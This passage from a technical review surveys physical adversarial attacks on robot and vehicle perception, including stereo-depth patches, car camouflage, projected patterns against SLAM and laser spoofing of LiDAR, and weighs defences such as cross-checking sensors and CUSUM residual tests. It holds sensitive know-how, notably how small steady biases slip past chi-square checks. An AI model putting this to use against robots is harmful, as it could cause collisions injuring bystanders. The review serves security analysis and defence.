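For the physical tests, Xing and colleagues printed patches of about 0.9 by 1.3 metres and mounted them on a white board. They photographed the board with a phone, then again after moving the phone 30 centimetres sideways. The stereo models placed the patch too far away, but the errors were smaller than in the edited images. The researchers attribute the smaller errors to changes in lighting and imprecise positioning of the phone.

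The researchers also held a patch in front of a RealSense D435i, which takes both images at once. The patch disrupted the depth readings at several angles, but they show this only in depth images and give no error figures. The tests demonstrate the attack on real cameras, but no robot acted on the readings.

### Whether a patch works on an unknown model

An attacker rarely knows which stereo model a robot runs. Liu and colleagues therefore optimised patches pixel by pixel on each of nine models and tested them on the other eight, using edited KITTI images. They repeated the experiment with attacks aimed at each of the four stages.

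| Stage that the patch targeted | Pairs with poor transfer |
|---|---|
| Features | 61 of 72 |
| Cost volume | 66 of 72 |
| Smoothing | 72 of 72 |
| Final disparity | 72 of 72 |

DepthVanish, by contrast, reports strong transfer between models. The two results are compatible if a pattern's structure transfers but its fine detail does not. DepthVanish forces its optimiser towards bold, repeated shapes, which exploit the matching process that all these models share. However, its evidence for transfer is mainly example images, and the paper mentions some unsatisfying results on KITTI.

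Liu and colleagues then built PatchHunter, which searches about 44,000 combinations of nine visual properties, such as brightness, shape and texture direction, instead of optimising individual pixels. A learning algorithm tries combinations and favours those that cause large depth errors. The attack needs only the model's output, and in one setting it never queries the target model. The successful patterns all had repeated blocks, many hollow areas and crisp texture. Changing any one of these properties made the attack noticeably weaker.

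This result strengthens the case that repeated patterns with gaps exploit a general weakness, because the search produced a design similar to DepthVanish's using a different method. It also means that keeping a robot's model secret offers limited protection.

Liu and colleagues tested PatchHunter on edited images, in the CARLA driving simulator and on a real ground vehicle with stereo cameras. Even in conditions such as poor light, the patterns could make the disparity wrong for more than 40% of the patch's pixels, while patches optimised pixel by pixel had almost no effect. A pixel counts as wrong only if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. For the parcel robot's box at 6 metres, the distance reading would have to be below 4.9 metres or above 7.6 metres.

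### Covering the whole object

Earlier physical attacks on distance estimates mostly targeted single cameras. A network that estimates depth from one image relies on learned clues, such as how large a car normally looks, so a texture can mislead it without causing any false matches. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) introduced 3D2Fool, which covers an entire vehicle so it works from more angles than a flat patch. Textures printed for physical model vehicles caused errors of more than 10 metres.

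In simulated comparisons, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, 2025) found that this texture did not carry over to stereo. Their own full-surface attack, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, optimises a car's texture with a renderer that draws the car from each camera's true position. When they used the left camera's position for both images, the texture had almost no effect. A stereo attack therefore has to model the small difference between the two views accurately during optimisation.

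They also chose a different goal. Pushing a car's estimated distance to infinity leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map, which other software could notice. The new texture gives the car the same estimated depth as its surroundings. The optimiser divides the car into an upper and a lower part, because the road beside the wheels is much closer than the background behind the roof. It then minimises

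$$L=\left(d_{\text{car}}^{\text{up}}-d_{\text{bg}}^{\text{up}}\right)^2+\left(d_{\text{car}}^{\text{low}}-d_{\text{bg}}^{\text{low}}\right)^2$$

where each $d$ is an average over the car or over the background just outside its outline. Further terms favour printable colours and smooth texture.

The table gives the results for five stereo models in the CARLA simulator and for real photographs of a model car. In the collision test, the open-source self-driving system Apollo planned the approaching car's path.

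| Measure | Plain car | Earlier flat patches | Full-surface texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's pixels that stand out from the background, simulation | 57–79% | 41–61% | 6–8% |
| Runs that ended in a collision, simulation | 0% | 4–17% | 62–76% |
| Car's pixels that stand out from the background, real model car | 40–56% | – | 7–10% |

In simulation, viewing direction made very little difference, with 5% to 7% of the car's pixels standing out at every heading tested. The share rose only slightly with distance, from 6% within 9 metres to 8% at 15 to 20 metres. A texture optimised for PSMNet also worked on two other models, where 9% and 13% of the pixels stood out. It transferred much better than the patches Liu and colleagues tested, perhaps because it covers the entire car and leaves no plain bodywork for the models to match correctly.

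The collisions happened only in simulation, and the physical evidence is weaker than the collision rates. Zhao, Huai and colleagues 3D-printed a car at one-thirtieth of full size and took 300 pairs of photographs with two phones to imitate KITTI's cameras. KITTI's lenses are 54 centimetres apart, which is 1.8 centimetres at that scale. Each phone is nearly 8 centimetres wide, so the lenses would be hard to place that close together, and a wider spacing would change the geometry. The photographs do show that a printed texture can blend a small object into its background.

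The researchers also made a car appear much closer, which could cause sudden braking. This affected 41% to 46% of the car's surface, compared with 55% to 60% for the blending attack. *DoubleStar* creates an obstacle where there is none by causing lens flare in a stereo camera from long range. The software then matches the flare as if it were an object.

### Why a correct pose does not help

The parcel robot uses its pose and the measured distance to place a box on its cost map, so a wrong distance puts the box in the wrong place even if the pose is accurate. Loop closure doesn't help, because it doesn't change the live distance reading.

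Suppose the robot stops when an obstacle ahead appears to be 1 metre away, and the stripes change the measured distance by a constant ratio. If they double it, the robot stops half a metre from the obstacle. If they reduce it to two-thirds of the true distance, the robot stops 1.5 metres away and may not pass through a gap that is wide enough. A false match may also come and go, in which case the box's measured distance jumps between 4, 6 and 12 metres from one frame to the next.

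The robot's movement can reveal a steady error in its distance readings. If a pattern doubles the reading for a stationary box 6 metres away, and the robot drives 1 metre towards it, the true distance falls to 5 metres but the reading falls from 12 metres to 10. On the map, the box appears to have moved 1 metre towards the robot. Cameras that view the box from widely separated positions would also give different locations for it.

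However, the readings are also consistent with a real object 12 metres away that is approaching as fast as the robot is driving. If the robot drives at one metre per second, a planner that tracks moving objects would calculate that the robot will reach the object in 6 seconds, which is the correct time for the stationary box. A planner that assumes the box is stationary would use only the robot's speed and calculate 12 seconds.

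## How a position error becomes a collision

A wrong pose or distance causes damage only when the robot acts on it. The planner has to turn the error into a different path, the motors have to follow it, and the robot has to travel far enough to use up the free space around it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) maps this chain for cars, ground robots and drones in a graph that shows how an attack introduces an error, which conditions let the error pass through localisation, planning and control, and when it has a physical effect.

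### Using up the clearance

Suppose the parcel robot is 0.4 metres wide and drives down the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide, so it has 0.8 metres of clearance on each side. If its heading estimate is wrong by 10 degrees, the planned path still runs straight down the corridor on the map, but the robot drives towards one of the walls. With clearance $c$ and heading error $\theta$, it reaches the wall after advancing

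$$d=\frac{c}{\tan\theta}$$

In this example $d$ is about 4.5 metres, which the robot covers in less than five seconds at one metre per second. With a 5-degree error, the robot would travel 9 metres before using up the clearance, and with a 1-degree error about 46 metres. An error can also build up gradually. The bias of 0.1 degrees per 10-centimetre step in the odometry example would bring the robot to the wall after about 9.6 metres.

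These figures assume that nothing corrects the robot's estimated position. Odometry alone can't correct it, because it calculates the position from the wrong heading and keeps placing the robot in the middle of the corridor. If the software can still measure the sideways position correctly, a heading error does much less harm. Many controllers steer towards a point on the route a fixed distance $L$ ahead, so they turn the robot back as it drifts, and it settles at an offset of $L\tan\theta$. If $L$ is one metre, a 10-degree error leaves the robot 18 centimetres off centre, with 62 centimetres to spare. To cause a collision, an attacker would have to corrupt the position as well.

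The direction of a position error also matters. An error of 0.8 metres across the corridor is enough to make the robot hit a wall, while an error of 1.5 metres along it leaves the side clearance unchanged. The root-mean-square errors in the SLAM experiments combine both directions, so they don't show how many runs would have ended in a collision.

### What can stop the robot in time

Obstacle sensors are the best safeguard in this example because they measure the distance to the wall without using the pose. At the start, the wall is 4.6 metres away in the direction the robot is actually moving. If the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 0.7 metres to stop from one metre per second, so the sensor only has to detect the wall before the side clearance shrinks to 12 centimetres. But the sensor can't protect the robot from glass or a stairwell that it doesn't detect, and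 it may fail if it relies on the same camera images that the pattern has corrupted.

A lower speed limit allows more time to react, though it doesn't change where the robot would hit the wall. Halving the speed cuts both the braking distance and the energy of an impact to a quarter. In the example, the robot approaches the wall at only 17 centimetres per second, measured at right angles to it, so the likely result is a scrape. But the robot could hit a person standing against the wall at nearly full speed, and the same error beside a stairwell could cause a fall.

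An emergency stop works only if something triggers it. A bystander might not notice the problem at first, because the robot is only 35 centimetres off centre after two metres. In the AoR experiments, Chen, Wang and colleagues could take over the robot by remote control at any time, but a delivery robot working alone has no operator beside it.

The robot's control system and mechanics can also correct for some errors. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of patches against robot arms, notes that trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy partly compensate for disturbed decisions on a real robot, though the arm still failed every physical task in the study. For a navigating robot, smoothing should help most against errors that change from frame to frame, and much less against a steady bias.

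### The AoR corridor test

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested an AoR patch in a closed loop in a real corridor 2 metres wide. They put a patch about 30 centimetres square on a rubbish bin and gave a wheeled robot a destination 8.5 metres away. The robot navigated using ORB-SLAM3. Without the patch, it drove straight to the destination. With the patch, ORB-SLAM3 mapped the corridor ahead as curved, and the robot started to turn towards the wall.

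Chen, Wang and colleagues observed the turn but inferred the collision from a diagram in which the trajectory estimated by ORB-SLAM3 crosses the corridor wall. They don't describe the robot touching the wall. The estimated trajectory is weak evidence of contact because the attack corrupts it. In the study's main corridor test, the estimate was wrong by up to 19 metres and put the robot outside the building, although the robot obviously hadn't driven through a wall.

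The turn is still important evidence that a stationary printed pattern can change a real robot's course. An average heading error of 5.4 degrees over the 8.5 metres would be enough to make a robot 0.4 metres wide hit the wall. But the account of the test doesn't give the number of runs or the robot's distance from the wall, and it mentions no obstacle sensor that could have stopped the robot. Xu and colleagues reported a physical collision, which is better evidence of contact, but their attack used a moving projection.

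Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could weaken once the robot changes course, but argue that it has already succeeded if the robot is far enough off course. This argument is reasonable for a narrow corridor, but in a wide hall the robot might lose sight of the patch and recover long before it reached an obstacle.

### Simulated drones that act on their estimates

Nemcovsky and colleagues tested their patches against TartanVO in a closed loop by simulating ten longer flights. A simple controller used TartanVO's position estimates to steer the drone towards a target near the patch. The simulator then rendered the next image from the drone's true position.

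After 45 metres of travel under attack, the estimated position was wrong by about 32 metres, or 71% of the distance travelled. Without the attack, the error was already about 28.5 metres, or 63%. The patch, the most effective of the four tested, therefore increased the error by only 12%, or 3.4 metres.

A drone with an error of 28.5 metres can't fly safely between buildings even without an attack. The test therefore doesn't show that the patch would cause a crash that wouldn't have happened anyway, and the researchers did not measure collisions. They also optimised the patches on 10-metre flights that began about 50 metres from the wall. A drone flying straight at the wall would get much closer, and the 30-metre patch would fill the width of its image from about 18 metres away. Looking larger might make the patch more effective, but the researchers had not optimised the patches for such close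 views.

Ebine and colleagues' 2025 attack, *Phantom Path*, uses a moving black-and-white pattern on a screen. When they pointed a stationary camera at the screen for 30 seconds, ORB-SLAM3 estimated that the camera had moved by up to 125 metres in simulation and up to 252 metres with a real camera and projector. If the software used only a single image stream, as the description suggests, the scale of these distances is arbitrary. In simulation, the attack became much weaker when the screen filled less than about half the view. The false movement fell from 81 metres at 54% of the view to 13 metres at 46%, where the software also lost track.

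The closed-loop test took place only in simulation. The drone started on the floor of a virtual warehouse, 60 metres from the screen, and tried to follow a straight route 3 metres above the floor. The pattern moved downwards, which made the drone appear to be climbing, so the controller lowered it. Descending could not cancel the error because the pattern kept moving. If the false climb were one metre per second, a drone flying at 3 metres would reach the floor in three seconds.

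With a screen 9 metres high and 12 metres wide, the drone's true path dropped about 70 metres below its starting point, though the paper's conclusion gives about 60 metres. Smaller screens caused smaller drops. The drone had started on the floor, so the simulation evidently didn't stop it from passing through. The crash is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a real drone could not have descended that far.

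It is unclear whether a real drone would respond in the same way. Ebine and colleagues used a simplified flight model and a controller that relied on ORB-SLAM3 for its position. ORB-SLAM3's estimates were wrong by several metres even without the attack. They acknowledge that commercial drones may have extra filtering or sensors. They also say the current attack requires the drone to come within about a metre of the projection, which limits where it could work.

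### Why fooling one component may not be enough

Research on traffic signs provides the clearest evidence that a successful attack on one component may not affect the whole system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested printed patterns designed to hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed the signs on a real road from 45 metres to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator, where the rest of a self-driving system tracked the signs, planned the route and applied the brakes.

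The most effective pattern succeeded 71% of the time on average against its detector, YOLOv2. But none of the patterns caused the simulated car to overrun a stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour in cases where it stopped correctly at an ordinary sign. The car's tracking software had always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

The 71% figure also exaggerates the pattern's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never detected an ordinary stop sign either, and those five contribute 56 of the 71 percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

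Tracking makes an object harder to hide because the software keeps tracking it through brief gaps in detection. With one of the settings tested, the tracker drops a sign only after six missed frames in a row. If the detector independently misses 90% of frames, the chance that it misses any particular six in a row is 53%. For a tracker that waits for 40 missed frames in a row, the equivalent chance is 1.5%.

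Commercial cars may remember signs for even longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding patterns on four commercial car models. The patterns worked every time in two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers. The researchers suggest that a major reason is that the cars remember a sign and its location until they have passed it.

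This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed every time the system could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs only one detection. If there are $n$ independent chances and the attack succeeds with probability $p$ each time, then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a robot has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time hides the sign in only 12% of runs, because it must succeed every time. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time creates a fake sign in 88% of runs, because it needs to succeed only once. Chen, Tu and colleagues' goal-hiding patches faced the same difficulty as the sign-hiding attack.

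The same reasoning applies to some attacks on localisation. A false loop closure is like a fake sign, because the software only has to accept it once for the map to change. Preventing relocalisation is more like hiding a sign, because a few good images may be enough for the robot to recover. Odometry bias fits neither case, because no single frame has to be decisive. Small errors can accumulate until a reliable match to the map corrects them.

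There is little system-level research on localisation itself. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) began with 9,748 papers and kept 21 that showed an attack on a neural network causing the whole vehicle to fail. None of the 21 targeted localisation or mapping, perhaps because these modules are hard to simulate faithfully. The review doesn't show that no such work existed, since it omits Nemcovsky and colleagues' closed-loop test. It also excluded attacks on systems without neural networks, and its database search ended in January 2024, before the AoR and Phantom Path papers appeared.

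### The attackers' reply

In the 2023 stop-sign study, Wang, Luo and colleagues also argue that the earlier attacks failed because their designers ignored how the car drives and brakes. Their method, SysAdv, addresses this by optimising the pattern for the distances between where the detector first finds the sign and where the car can no longer stop in time. It also accounts for how often the sign appears at each size during a drive. At constant speed, the frequency of each size is proportional to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the sign's size in pixels, so the sign appears at 50 pixels four times as often as at 100.

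The table compares the original patterns with the redesigned ones. The detectors are three versions of YOLO, and each collision-relevant result comes from ten simulated runs. A dash marks speeds that the researchers left out because the car did not always stop correctly at an ordinary sign.

| Detector | Average rate of missed signs | Overran the line at 25 mph | Overran the line at 30 mph | Overran the line at 35 mph |
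|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The detectors missed signs 17 to 21 percentage points more often, but violations rose by about 70 points on average. The 10% result for YOLOv5 at 25 miles per hour required a further change to the pattern. Braking strength also mattered. At 35 miles per hour with gentler braking, even the original YOLOv5 pattern caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker.

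The criticism applies more to some targets than to others. A patterned T-shirt designed to hide pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs even before the redesign, and in 82% after it. These attacks required full knowledge of the detector, and the researchers did not test them on a complete self-driving system in the physical world.

A localisation attacker could similarly concentrate on places where the robot has little clearance and few chances to correct its pose. Xu and colleagues already do part of this by searching for vulnerable places on a route. The low success rates of attacks designed without considering the whole system therefore don't show that a better-planned attack would fail.

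### Harm without a collision

Safeguards can turn a possible collision into an unnecessary stop. Suppose the parcel robot is in a corridor 2 metres wide and its estimated position is wrong by $e$ metres across the corridor. Its sensors detect the real walls, but its stored map puts them $e$ metres to one side. If the planner treats both sets of walls as obstacles, the free space between them is $2-e$ metres wide. For a robot that needs one metre, including its safety margin, the planner will treat the corridor as blocked once the error exceeds one metre.

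If the pose estimate jumps, a mapped wall may appear to be directly in front of the robot and make it brake hard. A falsely detected object can have the same effect. Sudden braking can throw off a load or cause a following vehicle to crash. In the RPAU attack, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise, patches made drones crash into objects they had missed, veer off course, or freeze in response to objects that did not exist.

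A robot can also become stranded if it can't relocalise or if its map shows no way through. A short relocalisation delay, as in Xu and colleagues' physical test, would be minor for a parcel robot, but a false map could keep it from its destination for much longer. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn that a delivery robot using a distorted map could go to the wrong place and become trapped, but they did not demonstrate this in their test.

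A robot can arrive at the wrong place without coming too close to any obstacle. If office doors are 3 metres apart, an error of just over 1.5 metres along the corridor makes the wrong door the nearest match to the robot's destination. Obstacle sensors would not prevent the mistake because the route to that door is clear. A false loop closure could produce such an error, and Malone and colleagues write that false closures can cause catastrophic navigation failures. Xu and colleagues tested a false closure physically, but their test did not extend to a delivery to the wrong door.

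All the failures described here occurred in experiments or simulations, so they don't show how often such attacks happen in practice. A real attack could be hard to identify afterwards, since a robot that scrapes a wall near a patterned poster may have an ordinary localisation fault.

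## Cross-checking with more cameras and other sensors

A robot can catch a wrong position estimate by comparing it with a second measurement, unless the pattern has corrupted both. Suppose the parcel robot has three cameras, and a pattern misleads each one 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three cameras fail at once only 0.1% of the time. If whatever misleads one camera also misleads the others, all three can fail at once as often as 10% of the time, in which case the extra cameras provide no protection.

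Even partial dependence between camera failures can remove most of the benefit of cross-checking. Suppose each of three cameras fails in 10% of frames, including 5% in which the pattern misleads all three at once, and their other failures are independent. All three then fail together in about 5% of frames, which is 50 times the 0.1% rate expected if all failures were independent.

### Early tests with several cameras

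In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) measured joint failures with real cameras. They placed three webcams in a row, 70 centimetres apart, facing a screen that displayed the patches from 1 to 2 metres away. Each webcam fed its own copy of the object detector YOLOv3. They counted an attack as successful on a camera if its detector reported the attacker's chosen object, such as a stop sign, with a score above 50%.

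Patches from an older method, designed for one camera at a time, misled at least one camera in 51% of tests. The new method renders each patch from three camera positions during optimisation, and its patches misled at least one camera in 71% of tests. The share of tests in which all three cameras were misled rose by 11 percentage points.

The cameras' failures were far from independent. The older patches misled all three cameras in 48% of tests with a person as the target, 37% with a car, and almost none with traffic lights and stop signs, for an average of about 21%. They misled at least one camera in 51% of tests. If the cameras had failed independently, patches with that rate would have misled all three only about 1% of the time. Much of the dependence probably arises because some patches are strong enough to mislead every camera while others mislead none, and an attacker would naturally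 choose a strong one.

Wide spacing between cameras helps because each camera then views the pattern from a different angle. From one metre away, the outer webcams viewed the screen at 35 degrees to the perpendicular. If a robot has two lenses 12 centimetres apart on its front, their viewing angles to a poster two metres away differ by less than 4 degrees, so a pattern that misleads one will usually mislead the other. When the researchers displayed pictures of the older patches on a billboard turned at various angles, the share that misled all three cameras fell from 48% to 3% for the person and from 37% to 7% for the car.

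Those detectors worked separately. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) attacked MVDet and MVDeTr, two systems that combine the views before deciding what is there. They used recordings from seven fixed cameras around a courtyard and edited patches onto every person in every view. Both systems project what each camera detects onto a shared map of the ground. MVDeTr also uses a transformer, a type of neural network, to link cues across the views. The score in the table falls when a system misses people or detects people who aren't there.

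| Patch | MVDet | MVDeTr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Two patches designed for a single view | 0.78 and 0.62 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Optimised across views against MVDet | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Optimised across views against MVDeTr | – | 0.34 |

The success rates of 73% and 62% that the paper reports for the two new attacks are relative drops in the score, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The patch made for MVDet had no effect on MVDeTr, so the attacker had to know which system was in use. The attack on MVDeTr is also less realistic, because it puts one patch in each camera's image and the published procedure does not ensure that the seven patches correspond to a single object in the courtyard.

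### Current multi-camera models

Many recent driving models combine images from six cameras around a car into a bird's-eye view, a map of its surroundings seen from above. *SABER* (2025) notes that, in early studies, this design and the use of several frames generally made models more robust to flat patches. Newer attacks cover whole objects instead.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi in printed camouflage and photographed it with a six-camera rig. The table shows the share of cars that a model detected with normal paint but missed with camouflage. The researchers used only BEVFormer-base to design the multi-view texture.

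| Model | Camouflage designed for single views | Camouflage designed for several views |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 30% | 50% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29% | 47% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 43% | 64% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35% | 42% |

On the three models that the researchers had not used to create the attack, the multi-view camouflage succeeded 51% of the time on average, against 36% for the single-view one. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers used the older texture as published, without re-optimising it for their car. The test was physical and used current models, but no vehicle acted on the results. In simulation, a small patch from an earlier study lowered BEVFormer-base's detection score only from 0.62 to 0.60, while the full camouflage lowered it to 0.19.

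Such a rig can do less cross-checking than one might expect from six cameras. The cameras point outwards in different directions, so a nearby car usually appears in only one or two of them. The others widen the field of view but provide no additional view of that car.

Earlier frames are also a limited check if they show the same altered object. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) digitally inserted a traffic cone with an adversarial surface into recorded driving scenes. BEVFormer, which keeps a memory of past frames, missed the cone in 71% of cases when those frames showed an ordinary cone, and in 86% when they showed the altered one. A robot approaching a fixed poster is in the second situation because its earlier frames already show the poster.

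Training on adversarial examples can help. After Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 500 simulated images of their camouflage, BEVFormer-base's score returned to 0.62. BEVFormer-small's score rose from 0.29 to 0.48, still well below its original 0.72. The test used the same camouflage as the training, so it doesn't measure how well the models would perform against a new one.

All of these studies concern object detection. No one appears to have published a measurement of how a patch affects the pose estimate of a robot with several cameras. A rear-facing camera should help more than a second forward-facing one, but if the front and rear cameras give different estimates of the robot's motion, the difference alone doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

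### Wheels and inertial sensors

Wheel encoders count how far each wheel has turned, and no pattern on a wall can change that count. They measure distance well on a hard floor but heading poorly, because slipping or a slight difference in wheel size looks like a turn. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) fills this gap because its gyroscopes measure rotation. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed.

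At one metre per second, the heading bias in the odometry example adds a false turn of one degree per second to the camera's estimate. After ten seconds, the camera's heading is off by 10 degrees, while that of a gyroscope drifting by 0.02 degrees per second is off by 0.2. Comparing the two headings would reveal the error long before the robot reached a wall.

Inertial position estimates deteriorate much faster than heading, because the software has to add up acceleration twice. A constant acceleration error $a$ produces a position error of

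$$e=\tfrac12at^2$$

*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) measured in-flight position errors of about 8 centimetres after 4 seconds without camera images and 25 to 30 centimetres after 7 seconds. These figures correspond to an acceleration error of about 0.01 m/s², which would produce a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. An IMU can therefore check the camera's position estimate for a few seconds but can't replace it for a whole delivery.

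Accelerometers also give the same reading whether a robot is moving at constant speed or standing still. If a moving projection makes a drone's software register a climb that reaches 1 m/s within one second, the IMU should have measured an acceleration of 1 m/s², so the conflict is obvious. But if the false speed builds up over 100 seconds, the expected acceleration is only 0.01 m/s², which is within the sensor's error. A ground robot can also check its wheel encoders, which show whether the wheels are turning.

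Visual-inertial odometry combines camera and IMU data into a single estimate, but D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues note in *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) that it can still degrade in places with repetitive or poor texture. Their drone responds by dropping markers or marking the walls to create new landmarks. In a real corridor, this method reduced position error by about 35%, although a motion-capture system controlled the flight and there were only five runs per configuration.

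Combining the sensors can also hide an attack. The software usually estimates the gyroscope's drift by comparing its readings with the camera images, so it may treat a small, steady false turn in the images as drift and wrongly adjust the accurate gyroscope readings to match. Strictly limiting the drift estimate reduces this risk, as does keeping a separate motion estimate that never uses the camera.

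Xu and colleagues recommend fusing cameras with LiDAR and inertial sensors as a defence against their SLAM attacks, and Ebine and colleagues recommend the same against projected video. Neither group measured how well it works. The closest measurement for a camera and IMU is still the test of LBDU-VIO, which used steadily shifted images and no patch.

### Rejecting sudden jumps

Robots commonly combine sensors with a filter that alternates between prediction and correction. It predicts the next position from the wheels and IMU, compares the prediction with the camera's estimate, and moves part of the way towards the camera. Before correcting, it can check whether the two are close enough. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) describes a standard version called the chi-square test. The difference between the measurement $y_k$ and its prediction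 $\hat y_k$ is the *residual* $r_k$, and the filter accepts the measurement if

$$r_k^{\top}S_k^{-1}r_k\le\varepsilon,\qquad r_k=y_k-\hat y_k$$

where $S_k$ describes how large the residuals normally are. The designer chooses the threshold $\varepsilon$ by deciding how many good measurements the filter may reject.

Suppose the parcel robot checks its sideways position ten times a second. Residuals normally have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 centimetres, and the filter is set to reject 1% of good measurements, so it accepts measurements within 12.9 centimetres of the prediction. If the camera's estimate suddenly jumps by 50 centimetres, the filter rejects it and relies on the other sensors.

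That protection is temporary if the camera's estimate stays wrong. Each prediction made without the camera is less certain than the last, so the filter accepts larger residuals. If every step adds 1 centimetre of random uncertainty, the filter will accept the 50-centimetre error after about 350 updates, or 35 seconds. The robot has to stop or find another way to correct its position estimate before then.

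### Accumulating small disagreements

A small, steady bias can pass the same check from the start. When the filter accepts a measurement, it corrects the prediction by a fraction $K$ of the residual, and the next prediction starts from the corrected position. The prediction therefore follows the camera's error. If that error grows by $b$ at each update, the residual settles at

$$r=\frac{b}{K}$$

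With $K=0.2$ and a bias that grows by 1 centimetre per update, the residual settles at 5 centimetres, below the 12.9-centimetre limit. Random noise pushes about 6% of measurements over the limit, but the filter accepts the rest. After 100 updates, or ten seconds, the estimated position is wrong by about 96 centimetres.

A test that adds up the residuals can detect this, because ordinary noise changes sign and a bias does not. One method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

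$$c_k=\max\left(0,\;c_{k-1}+\frac{r_k}{\sigma}-\kappa\right)$$

The allowance $\kappa$ makes the sum fall back towards zero when the residuals are only noise. The software raises an alarm when $c_k$ exceeds a threshold $h$, and a second sum with the opposite sign detects errors in the other direction. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $h=10$, noise that fits the assumed model would cause a false alarm about once every two hours of driving. The table compares the two tests on the example above.

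| Bias in the camera's estimate | Measurements that the chi-square test rejects | Position error after 100 updates, chi-square test only | Typical CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm per update | 6% | 96 cm | After 28 updates, with an error of 24 cm |
| 0.4 cm per update | 2% | 38 cm | After 300 updates, with an error of 1.2 m |

The smaller bias passes both tests for a long time, but a single poster may not stay in view long enough for a large error to build up. If the robot sees the poster for five seconds, a bias of 0.4 centimetres per update produces an error of about 18 centimetres, which is less than the robot's 80 centimetres of clearance. The attacker would need a series of posters or a place where the robot moves slowly.

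Checking a group of recent residuals together can still miss a steady drift. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) shows that, as measurements become more frequent, a chi-square test over a time window comes to respond only to the jitter in the residuals, which a steady drift does not change. A test based on the likelihood of the whole sequence does respond to the drift.

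Tests that accumulate errors over time are also harder to evade. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) points out that an attacker who knows a chi-square limit can stay below it, but staying below a CUSUM limit also requires knowing the current value of the sum, which is not normally exposed. A printed pattern couldn't respond to that value even if the attacker knew it.

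Unlike AoR's texture detector, these tests don't have to recognise the pattern, but they depend on a realistic estimate of $\sigma$. If the software sets $\sigma$ at 15 centimetres when the true value is 5, it accepts residuals of up to 39 centimetres. If it sets $\sigma$ at 2 centimetres, it rejects about 30% of good measurements. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026) argues that SLAM researchers have neglected this kind of uncertainty estimate in favour of benchmark scores, so a system with excellent average accuracy may still estimate its own errors poorly.

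After an alarm, driving on without the camera may be the wrong response. In *Portable Active Recovery*, flights that hovered or backed up until familiar texture came into view cut the accumulated error to 2% to 8% of its previous size as soon as the images returned. Backing up would also move a robot further from a suspicious poster, although the poster might still be in view.

### What LiDAR adds

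LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses. Printing a pattern on a flat wall does not change the wall's shape, so LiDAR can provide a position estimate that the pattern barely affects. In a plain corridor, LiDAR measures the robot's heading and its distance to the side walls well, but it locates the robot poorly along the corridor because smooth walls give the same readings from one metre to the next. Wheel encoders complement LiDAR well because they are best at measuring distance travelled. For drones, Ebine and colleagues note that a LiDAR unit's weight is a serious drawback because it shortens flight time.

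The benefit of extra sensors depends on how the software combines their data. Cui and colleagues tested two detectors that use both cameras and LiDAR. In one experiment they changed only the cone's colours and left the LiDAR data as it would be for an ordinary cone. BEVFusion then missed 23% of the cones it had previously detected, while DeepInteraction, which relied heavily on the camera, missed all of them. When the attack also moved parts of the cone's surface by up to 10 centimetres, BEVFusion missed 81%. These were white-box attacks on edited recordings, and nobody built the cones.

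A robot that adds LiDAR points directly to its cost map avoids this weakness, because the points mark the space as occupied whether or not a neural network recognises a cone.

### Attacks on the other sensors

An attacker can also target LiDAR. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a roadside laser to insert false points into LiDAR scans. The points form a wall or corner that moves from 1 to 50 metres away over five seconds, then starts again. It moves about 98 centimetres between scans, just under the one-metre limit beyond which the SLAM software would discard the match.

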